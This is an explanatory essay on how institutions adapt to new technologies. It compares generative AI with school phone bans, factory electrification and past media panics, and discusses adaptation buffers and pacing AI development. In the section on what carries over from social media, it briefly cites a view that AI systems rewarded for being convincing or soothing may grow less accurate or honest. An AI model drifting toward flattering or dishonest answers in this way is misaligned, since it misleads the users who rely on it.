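The comparison with AI is imperfect because factories were slow both to buy motors and to reorganise around them, whereas people took up generative AI quickly. It does fit economists' finding that many people use AI at work, but not intensively. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at the same stage as the factory owner who replaced one big engine with another.

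### Phones in schools

In the factory case, slow adaptation meant lost output. Phones in schools are a better guide to how institutions deal with a technology that people bring in without asking.

#### Early bans and their reversal

Schools began banning mobile devices almost 20 years before the iPhone. In 1988 administrators in Dade County, Florida, banned pagers, which they associated with drug dealing. Fifty other American school districts did the same that year, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a policy research centre. In 1989 Maryland became the first state to ban both pagers and mobile phones in schools. A pupil who broke the law risked a $2,500 fine or six months in jail.

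Phones then became cheap, and most pupils were clearly using them to talk to friends and parents. According to EBSCO's *Cell Phones in School*, many legislators concluded that policing them was impractical. Parents had another reason to object to bans after the shootings at Columbine High School in April 1999, when students and teachers used mobile phones to call their families and the police. In March 2000, Education Week reported that some districts were reconsidering their bans and that a Maryland legislator had introduced a bill to change the state's law.

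New York City went back and forth for longer. It banned mobile devices in schools in 1988, enforced the ban unevenly, cracked down in 2006 and dropped the ban in 2015 (Hendrie, 2024, *Cellphones in Schools*). Meanwhile, some teachers argued for using phones in lessons, and in 2010 one asked how pupils could otherwise prepare for the "real world". Hendrie notes that people now make the same argument about AI in schools.

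#### The bans return

School phone bans have come back quickly in the 2020s. The first half of the table shows the share of American public schools that prohibited non-academic phone use (Hendrie). The second half shows the share of countries with a national ban, according to UNESCO, the UN's education agency (reported in Business Today, 2026).

| Date | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | US public schools with a ban | 91% |
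| 2015–16 | US public schools with a ban | 66% |
| 2021–22 | US public schools with a ban | 76% |
| June 2023 | Countries with a national ban | 24% |
| Early 2025 | Countries with a national ban | 40% |
| March 2026 | Countries with a national ban | 58% |

The 58% represents 114 education systems. In the United States, Florida passed the first of the new statewide laws in May 2023. By May 5, 2026, 22 states and the District of Columbia banned phones for the whole school day, and another 19 had some kind of restriction or policy, according to K-12 Dive. A few governments have reversed decisions to ban phones. Britain announced a ban in 2021 and abandoned it early in 2022, leaving the decision to head teachers, according to the University of Birmingham's *A global ban on smartphones in schools*. Saudi Arabia reversed its ban after disability groups objected that some pupils needed phones for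 medical reasons, according to the GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025).

Having a rule is a poor measure of adaptation. Nine in ten American schools prohibited non-academic phone use in 2009–10, before most pupils owned a smartphone, but the bans did not solve the problem of phones in schools. The figure counts every school with such a rule, whether or not the school enforced it.

#### What evaluations found

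In England, where schools have set their own phone rules, Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025), in *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*, found that 1,245 of 1,341 state secondary schools (93%) already banned recreational phone use during the school day. They compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 across 20 of these schools and 10 that allowed it. Pupils in the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours. But their total phone use over the week was no lower, so they may have caught up at home, and their mental wellbeing was about the same. The two groups' wellbeing scores differed by half a point on a scale from 14 to 70, and the uncertainty range excluded the three-point difference that the researchers had set as the smallest that would matter.

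The study compared schools with different rules at a single point in time, so it can't show what happens when a school changes its rule. The restrictive schools may have had worse problems to begin with. Most of the restrictions were also mild, with pupils at 16 of the 20 restrictive schools keeping their phones in their bags, switched off.

Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, studied one of the ten largest school districts in the United States before and after Florida's ban. The state required a ban only during lessons, but the district made pupils keep phones silenced and in their bags all day. Because the ban covered every school, there was no unaffected group to compare with. The study instead compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. To estimate earlier use, it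 took location data from phones and measured how much more phone activity each school had on ordinary days than on days when only staff came in. Any effect of the ban should have been largest in the schools with the heaviest use.

In the first month of the phone ban, the district only warned pupils who broke it. After it began to punish them in September 2023, suspensions more than doubled in a month. Over the first year, the ban raised suspensions by 12%, and in-school suspensions of Black pupils by about 30%. Most of this increase had disappeared by the second year, though less completely in middle and high schools. Test scores then rose, and by the spring of the second year they were 1.1 percentiles higher, enough to move a pupil from 50th to about 51st out of 100. Unexcused absences also fell, which Figlio and Özek think explains nearly half of the test score gain in middle and high schools.

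The largest study covers Yondr's lockable phone pouches, which nearly 5,000 American schools used by 2026. Pupils seal their phones in the pouches on arrival and unlock the pouches with a magnet at the end of the day. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared schools that adopted the pouches with similar schools that did not. The pouches clearly reduced phone use. Teachers in the adopting schools reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%.

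Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year and then fell back, much as in Florida. Pupils' well-being dropped by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the second it was about 0.16 above its starting level. That gain is nearly twice what Allcott and other colleagues measured in 2020 from quitting Facebook for a month. Test scores hardly changed on average, and the estimates rule out an average gain larger than 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose slightly in high schools and fell slightly in middle schools.

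The second-year recovery in well-being is less certain than it looks. Only the schools that adopted pouches earliest have several years of results, and they may differ from later adopters. The researchers say they can't fully separate that difference from a real recovery over time. Still, Florida had the same pattern of a bad first year and a better second one under a different kind of ban.

Newspapers disagreed about what a third large American study showed when it came out in November 2026. *Students Made More Math, Reading Progress After Their Schools Banned Phones* (Prothero, 2026) emphasised that achievement had grown faster under strict bans, while *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) emphasised how little pupils had gained. Both descriptions can be accurate. *School Phone Bans Show Small Learning Gains. Are They Worth It?* (Schneid, 2026)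 discusses the cost of phone pouches and the difficulty of enforcing their use. At the $25 to $30 a pouch that one New York district paid, a school of 1,000 pupils would spend at most $30,000, so even a small gain might be worth the money. The staff time spent on enforcement is harder to price.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Allcott and colleagues list studies that found academic gains from bans in England, Spain, Norway and Rio de Janeiro, but none in Sweden. IRTIS's *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (2026), an analysis of 21 countries by Czech researchers, linked bans to less distraction but, in several countries, to more disruption in lessons, possibly because pupils without phones talk instead.

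#### What had to change

Making the phone rule was easier than carrying it out. Schools needed somewhere to put the phones, and a company founded in 2014 offered lockable pouches that it had first supplied to concert venues. Staff had to agree to enforce the rule in every classroom, since a pupil who can use a phone in one lesson will expect to in the next. Parents had to accept calling the school office to reach a child. Schools wrote exceptions for pupils who monitor a medical condition by phone, and procedures for unlocking the pouches in an emergency. In the American studies, pupils took about a year to get used to the rule.

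The end of 2012, when half of American adults owned a smartphone, is a fairer starting point for measuring the delay than 1988, because the bans of that year were aimed at pagers and drug dealing. About 13 years later, most countries had a national ban. Once governments decided to act, the share of countries with a ban more than doubled in under three years.

How people judge a reform also depends on when they look at the results. After one year of Florida's ban, a school board would have seen more suspensions and little sign of learning gains, and could reasonably have scrapped it. A year later, it would have seen the opposite. If adapting usually makes things worse before it makes them better, a society that acts early on AI will sometimes abandon good rules during their worst year.

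### Do institutions slow AI down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and their newsletter of the same name that there will be time to adapt to AI. They say that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to any effect on society, that benefits and harms both arise when people put AI to use, and that each link in the chain offers a chance to influence the outcome.

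A model that reads X-rays better than a radiologist is an invention. Someone must turn it into a product that works with a hospital's scanners, and a few hospitals have to try it. Hospitals in general must then reorganise around it, which requires a regulator's approval, insurers' agreement to pay for it, and a decision on who is liable for a missed tumour. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that each of these stages has a speed limit, and his main historical analogy is the electrification of factories. He adds that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows how quickly products improve. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

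He also notes in his slides that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming that an hour with AI produces a quarter more than an hour without it, he put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. By August 2026 the share of hours had risen to 5.3%, which on the same assumption would mean a gain of about 1.3%.

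Phones in schools support part of this view. Schools eventually adapted at the point of use, without any change to the phones. But the argument is incomplete, because institutions don't always control when people start using a technology. A hospital can refuse to install software, so it controls when AI starts reading its X-rays. Schools never decided to let smartphones in. Pupils brought them, and schools were reacting from the start. Institutions can slow AI down where they control its adoption, as in medicine or aviation, but they have much less control over a teenager with a companion chatbot or an employee who uses ChatGPT without telling anyone.

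#### Faster than institutions

Some critics object to predicting AI's effects from those of past technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but doesn't think this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. She suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may still be right, for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks that because AI is unusual, a country can't safely slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up.

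Other critics point to the speed of AI research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could accelerate well beyond the pace institutions are used to. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, mentions economic models in which years of progress at the current rate happen in months.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other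 developers go faster. But METR has challenged Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

If that rate lasted, AI would advance as much in the two years American schools needed to get through the disruption of a phone ban as it would have in four years at the older pace. By the time a rule written for one generation of models had settled in, companies might have replaced those models several times.

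This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a way to check the answer, but reorganising a hospital has neither, and faster progress in AI doesn't make insurers meet more often. Capabilities could improve quickly for years while most hospitals and courts changed slowly.

The sides disagree most about uses that need nobody's permission. A criminal who uses AI to break into a company's computers doesn't wait for a regulator. An AI company that uses its own models for research is both developer and customer, so it can put new capabilities to use very quickly. Institutions barely slow these uses, while defenders have budgets and procurement rules that make them slower than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and that many limits on what an attacker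 can do lie outside the AI system. This is plausible for a bank with a good security team, but less so for a small town's water company.

### Raising the capacity to adapt

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling the development of powerful AI gets harder as more organisations become able to build it, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want governments to do more to limit the harm from AI that is already in use.

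"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts the possible measures by when they act. A measure can help society avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it while it is happening, or remedy the damage afterwards, all without changing what the AI system can do. Suppose a criminal uses AI to clone a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money. Phone companies could help people avoid some of these calls by blocking numbers known for fraud. The father's bank could defend him by holding any large transfer to a new account for a day. If he loses the money anyway, a law requiring banks to refund victims would remedy the loss.

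Society also has to keep adapting as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, work out a response, and carry it out. They call a society resilient if it can do this well. With phones in schools, teachers recognised the problem long before anyone could measure a response, and the third step took longest. For AI, governments could speed up each step in a different way, for example by paying for outside research on risks, or by giving schools and small firms money to make changes that large firms can afford on their own.

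In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed that this work has to happen during an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point when it becomes widely available (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). The first model that can do something new usually comes from a large company, which can restrict access to it, and cheaper copies follow.

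Suppose a new model costs $100 million to build and can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. If the cost of matching it falls tenfold each year, a criminal group with $1 million can afford to build an equivalent after two years. Governments can use this two-year buffer to find and fix the flaws with the same model, while only a few companies have it. If the cost fell a hundredfold each year, the buffer would last only one year, so faster progress gives defenders less time as well as more to do.

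Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to people who want to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. She considers her approach more realistic and less authoritarian. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains why the nuclear comparison is discouraging. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was workable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equally reliable bottleneck.

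A buffer's value depends on what people do during it. Nobody announces when one begins, and an agency may spend half of it deciding whether the threat is real. Some capabilities may have too short a buffer to be useful, because a rival publishes a similar model within months. The idea hardly helps with harms like attachment to chatbots, since companies release companion apps to everyone at once.

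### Buying time

If buffers are too short, slowing development could lengthen them. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with risks and strengthen oversight (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi, OpenAI responded that progress might some day become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Zvi argues that companies and governments must prepare for this in advance, because they won't be able to arrange a slowdown in a hurry.

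According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The project is a nonprofit known for its forecasts of dangerous AI.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Smaller-scale research would continue. In December the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

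Some rough arithmetic shows how delaying a training run by six weeks can postpone the dangerous capability by only a few days. Suppose the delay holds up only a quarter of Anthropic's progress, because its smaller experiments continue. The company then loses about ten days. Suppose also that Anthropic has a one in four chance of being the first to develop the capability. If another company gets there first, Anthropic's delay makes no difference, so the average postponement is a quarter of ten days, or about two and a half. The fractions are invented, and the forecasters' model is more complicated.

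The same calculation suggests that if every leading company paused for six weeks in the same way, the world would gain about ten days. If they also stopped their smaller experiments, it would gain all 42 days. Most of the benefit depends on agreement between companies, which is why the letter's signatories wanted the option in place beforehand.

Two or three days are too short to help a school or a court. But Anthropic said the time was for its own security and alignment work, and its staff get the full six weeks for that. The delay may also make the next one easier by showing that a company can stop a planned training run without waiting for an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect little from either the extra work or the precedent, since they think action should focus on where people use AI.

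Delaying superintelligence until 2040 would give institutions about 13 years, roughly as long as schools took to get from widespread smartphones to bans in most countries. But time alone wouldn't be enough. Early in the smartphone period, New York City repealed its school phone ban.

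## Whether the comparison holds

Generative AI resembles smartphones and social media more in how companies run it than in how it affects its users. The precedent is therefore better evidence that knowledge and rules will come late than that AI will do the same kinds of harm. Some of the important differences between the products strengthen the case for acting early.

### How an argument from analogy works

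An argument from analogy starts with the features a new case shares with a known one and concludes that the new case probably shares a further feature too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes an example from pharmacology. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine to see whether they relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, as morphine does. The resemblance gave him a reason to test that guess, but it took tests on animals and eventually people to confirm it.

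The philosopher Mary Hesse analysed arguments from analogy in 1966, building on terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is the set of features the two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy covers features of the familiar case that nobody has yet established in the new one. For smartphones and AI, fast spread is part of the positive analogy, and the need to buy a device is part of the negative analogy. The effect of ten years of use on a child is still part of the neutral analogy.

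An analogy can fail even when the two cases share many features. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But none of these similarities is enough to produce life. Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the two cases differed in something essential to that link.

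Her rule may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His prediction was correct, although he knew of no causal link. But he treated the resemblance as a reason to run an experiment.

Smartphones could be a precedent for the harm AI might do or for how late the evidence about it arrives. The causal link is weak in the case of harm. If Instagram makes teenagers unhappy by showing them their classmates' parties, that is no reason to expect the same from a chatbot, which doesn't show them any. But if evidence about social media came late because companies released products before testing them and kept the data to themselves, the same causes should delay evidence about AI. This inference doesn't require the two technologies to be alike. *Analogy*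 (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, whether or not the things themselves are similar.

#### Which part of the technology?

Comparisons also go wrong when people don't specify what they are comparing. In *AI is (not) the new*, three Google researchers call loose comparisons between whole technologies "gestalt analogies". They want people to say where in human life each technology acts, what principle it works on there, and through what mechanism.

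A social media feed takes up teenagers' free time, using software that ranks posts to hold their attention. A homework chatbot affects schoolwork, and it supplies answers using a model that predicts text. A two-hour daily limit like the one Meta accepted makes some sense for the feed, if the harm grows with the hours. But a pupil can get a chatbot to write her essay in five minutes, so a time limit wouldn't protect her learning. A limit might suit a companion chatbot, which competes for her evenings much as the feed does.

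The researchers also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. The printing press was bound to produce thousands of identical copies, but splitting the Catholic Church also took translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect reformers. A language model blends its sources before it writes an answer, so readers lose sight of where a claim came from, and the researchers think adding citations afterwards can't fully repair this. A chatbot's advertisements and flirtatious manner are contingent, because a company could reverse them. Acting early helps most with choices like these, before a business depends on them. The researchers concede that people will disagree about which consequences are structural.

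### Where AI differs

Social media benefits from network effects, meaning a service becomes more useful as more people join. A student who leaves Instagram loses a way to keep up with her classmates. If she switches from ChatGPT to Gemini, she may lose some saved conversations, but the new chatbot will work just as well if none of her friends use it. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes AI models as fairly interchangeable and easy to switch between, though it raises concerns about lock-in as AI companies start selling products built on their models. This difference from social media weakens the premise that people will find AI hard to do without, at least in private life. It matters less at school and work, where competition can create a collective trap even without network effects.

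People also don't need to buy a device to start using AI, so the premise about fast spread fits AI better than it fits smartphones. This removes a chance for someone to say no, since a child usually gets a smartphone only when a parent agrees to pay for it. But having no device to sell can also make late rules easier to apply. Apple couldn't take back the phones it had sold, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for everyone overnight. Social media companies can do the same with their apps, so AI differs in this way only from phones, and the difference disappears when people download a model and run it themselves.

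Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Huamani and Ortutay that it was "much easier to point to the upsides" of AI for teenagers than those of social media, because they use it for tutoring and legitimate homework help. She therefore doubts that limits on hours, like those in Meta's settlement, would suit AI. This affects the argument's conclusion more than its premises, because people lose more when a more useful product is held back. But Kreps was comparing AI with social media, and AI's advantage over smartphones is smaller because phones also provide maps, a camera and a way to call home. Some of AI's apparent benefits may also turn out not to exist, like the progress that the Turkish pupils seemed to be making with an ordinary chatbot.

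Outsiders can see less of what a chatbot does because its conversations are private. Belli points out that an outside audit might need users to donate their conversations, which takes a lot of time. Gürsun, in *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI*, contrasts a social media feed, where many voices compete, with an assistant that gives each person a single account of events, which may differ from the one it gives others.

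The premise that evidence arrives late therefore applies more strongly to AI. Chatbot companies have transcripts, but researchers lack access to them. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a legal route to large platforms' data. A similar right for chatbot data, with protection for users' privacy, could make AI easier to study than social media was.

AI products also change within months, which is partly true of social media. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says that technology products change "on a daily or weekly basis" and that even a company's staff may not fully understand them. But most changes to Instagram affect what it shows people, while a new model can change what a chatbot is able to do, so evidence about AI goes out of date sooner.

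Finally, AI can harm people who never use it. A voice-cloning fraud, for example, can cost a father his savings even if he has never opened a chatbot. Avoiding AI doesn't protect people from such harms, and neither do age limits or parental controls. Smartphones can also harm people other than their owners, as when a texting driver hits a cyclist, but most of the worry about them concerns the owners themselves. The smartphone precedent therefore understates the case for early action on this kind of harm.

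### What carries over

In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that generative AI is the next step after search engines and social media rather than a revolution. All three use algorithms to shape what people read, depend on huge amounts of data and concentrate control in a few global companies. Abiri fears that treating AI as wholly new would leave it without the rules that search and social media also lacked for decades. He would adapt remedies proposed for social media, such as a legal duty on companies to put users' interests first when handling their data, much as doctors must with patients.

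The incentive to keep users engaged, which on social media comes from advertising, is the most familiar of these shared features. For a chatbot, this incentive depends on how the company makes money. If each answer costs a fifth of a cent to produce, a subscriber on a flat monthly fee who asks 100 extra questions costs the company 20 cents and brings in no extra revenue. If the company instead earned half a cent from an advertisement beside each answer, the same 100 questions would earn it 30 cents after costs.

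The figures are invented, but they illustrate why advertising in ChatGPT strengthens the comparison with social media. Subscriptions also carry a risk, because companies want customers to renew. Gürsun expects a system to gradually become less accurate or honest if companies reward it for being convincing or soothing.

Companies control data about AI in almost the same way as they control data about smartphones and social media. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that had let outsiders monitor what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. AI companies can stop sharing information just as easily unless a law requires them to share it. The psychologist Amy Orben and Matias argue that technology companies leave much of the research on their products' safety to university scientists, who have far less money, and obstruct those scientists' access to data. The companies then cite the lack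 of evidence when they resist regulation.

If Orben and Matias are right, one cause of both evidence lag and regulatory lag already affects AI. Voluntary safeguards do little to remove it, because a company can drop them at any time.

### Earlier alarms

Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, which many of them consumed much as an alcoholic drinks. Orben (2020) remarks in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio drama.

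Orben describes a four-stage cycle. She named it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever. First, the public starts to worry about a new technology, usually because of its effect on children. Politicians then gain attention by sharing the worry and leave the search for answers to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch because no theory carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

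In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Teenage aggression remained a problem, and later critics blamed it on television and video games.

This history suggests that people choose smartphones as the precedent with hindsight. Somebody who opposed television in 1955 could have cited comic books as proof of what happens when society acts too late. Smartphones come to mind because they are the latest worry and seem to have turned out badly, while people soon forget products that caused alarm and then failed to sell. A single case chosen for its outcome can't show how often alarms come true.

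But the earlier panics don't show that the technologies were harmless. According to Orben, research seldom settled the worry, and people mostly stopped asking when a newer technology came along. She thinks the precautionary principle, under which a company must show that its product is harmless, is extreme and could block useful inventions. But she also takes the Collingridge dilemma seriously. She suggests that expert panels recommend policies early, on incomplete evidence, while other researchers monitor the results so that governments can correct mistakes.

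In 2025 Orben and Matias went further and proposed that policymakers should need less evidence before testing remedies, and less still if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests.

### When a false alarm is worth it

Acting on alarms can be right even if most of them are false. Nesse (2018) uses this idea in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why evolution left people prone to panic attacks. If an animal loses 100 calories by running from a noise and would lose 10,000 in a lion attack, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. An animal that follows this rule may run from 99 harmless noises for every lion. More generally, a precaution that works is worth taking when the chance of harm is greater than the loss from the precaution divided by the loss from the harm.

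Suppose companion chatbots will do $50 million of damage if an alarm about them is true. A rule against sexual role-play with minors would prevent the damage and cost $1 million, so it would be worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 2%. If society acted on 100 such alarms and only three were true, it would spend $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage. Barring under-16s from every chatbot might cost $30 million in lost tutoring and other benefits, which would be worthwhile only if the chance exceeded 60%. If the ban stopped only half the harm because many children got round it, it would never be worthwhile.

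This reply therefore works for precautions that take little money or effort, but a long record of false alarms remains a good argument against those that take a lot. The sums also leave out the harm done when people hear too many warnings and start to ignore them, like a cook who takes the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever he makes toast.

Some evidence suggests that needless regulation is rarer than critics suppose. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases described as false alarms. They confirmed only four, including the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the regulation of the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the evidence was unsettled. Their definition keeps the number low, because it requires high confidence that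 the risk didn't exist and excludes alarms that never led to regulation. The panic about radio would probably not have counted. False alarms can also do harm, as the official response to swine flu led to some deaths.

### Other precedents

Choosing a different precedent changes the advice. If AI is like electricity or the personal computer, the main danger is that organisations will take decades to make good use of it. Governments should then pay for training and help hospitals and small firms to reorganise. They would handle AI's hazards as they handled those of electricity, where they set standards for wiring and appliances rather than limiting who could have power. This precedent suits AI in offices and factories but fits companion chatbots poorly, because people confide in them as they did not in electrical machines.

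If AI is like a medicine, a company should have to show that a product is safe and works before selling it. With social media, the burden of proof fell instead on parents, researchers and state attorneys general. But a pill stays the same after approval and treats a few known conditions, while a chatbot changes within months and is used for thousands of tasks. A regulator could test a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but would hardly know how to test a general-purpose one.

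Belli's preferred model, European food law, falls in between. A bakery doesn't need approval for each new loaf, but it is legally responsible for the bread's safety and must have documented procedures for ensuring it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a common-sense rule that an argument is stronger when several analogies support the same conclusion. The analogies for AI support different conclusions, probably because "generative AI" covers too many uses to have a single precedent. The same model might draft invoices for a builder and act as a therapist for his daughter.

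### If smartphones had waited five years

Suppose American regulators had treated the smartphone like a medicine in June 2007 and allowed only trial volunteers to have one until June 2012.

The researchers would have had a large group of people who had never owned a smartphone, which their successors lacked. Later experiments mostly asked existing users to stop. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use the language app Duolingo to explain how this can mislead. People who stop using it for a week after years of study will still speak the language about as well as before, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the app had taught them very little. Similarly, a teenager made anxious by years of social media might not recover during a month without it. A trial that gave people their first phone would have measured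 the effect of starting to use one.

Testing phones on volunteers scattered among people without them would still have shown little about effects on groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a US experiment in which Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The experiment produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Measuring only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes. To learn about the collective trap, the regulators would have had to give phones to whole schools and compare them with schools that had none.

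A bigger problem is that the regulators would have tested a phone without the apps that Haidt blames. The first iPhone had no app store and no front camera. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and Instagram's founders launched their app in 2010 because millions of people already owned phones that could run it. With only a few thousand trial volunteers as customers, developers would have had little reason to write such apps. The regulators might well have found in 2012 that a device for calls, email and maps did no harm, and the apps would have arrived after they approved it. Research on mobile phones and cancer had a similar problem. Hansen and Tickner note that most of it covered analogue phones even though digital ones had become standard, and that reviewers couldn't rule out risks from more than ten years of use.

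The delay would have had serious drawbacks. By February 2012 about 45% of American adults had bought a smartphone, and nearly all of them would have had to wait for one. Some would have had no other way to get online. The delay would also have protected teenagers less than it seems, because they could still use Facebook on a home computer.

Researchers would have learned more, at less cost, from shorter trials that followed the product as it changed, such as a staggered release of Instagram to schools. The Turkish maths trial produced a useful result in only four sessions. A five-year hold on ChatGPT would still have about a year left, and the volunteers would be using the 2022 version.
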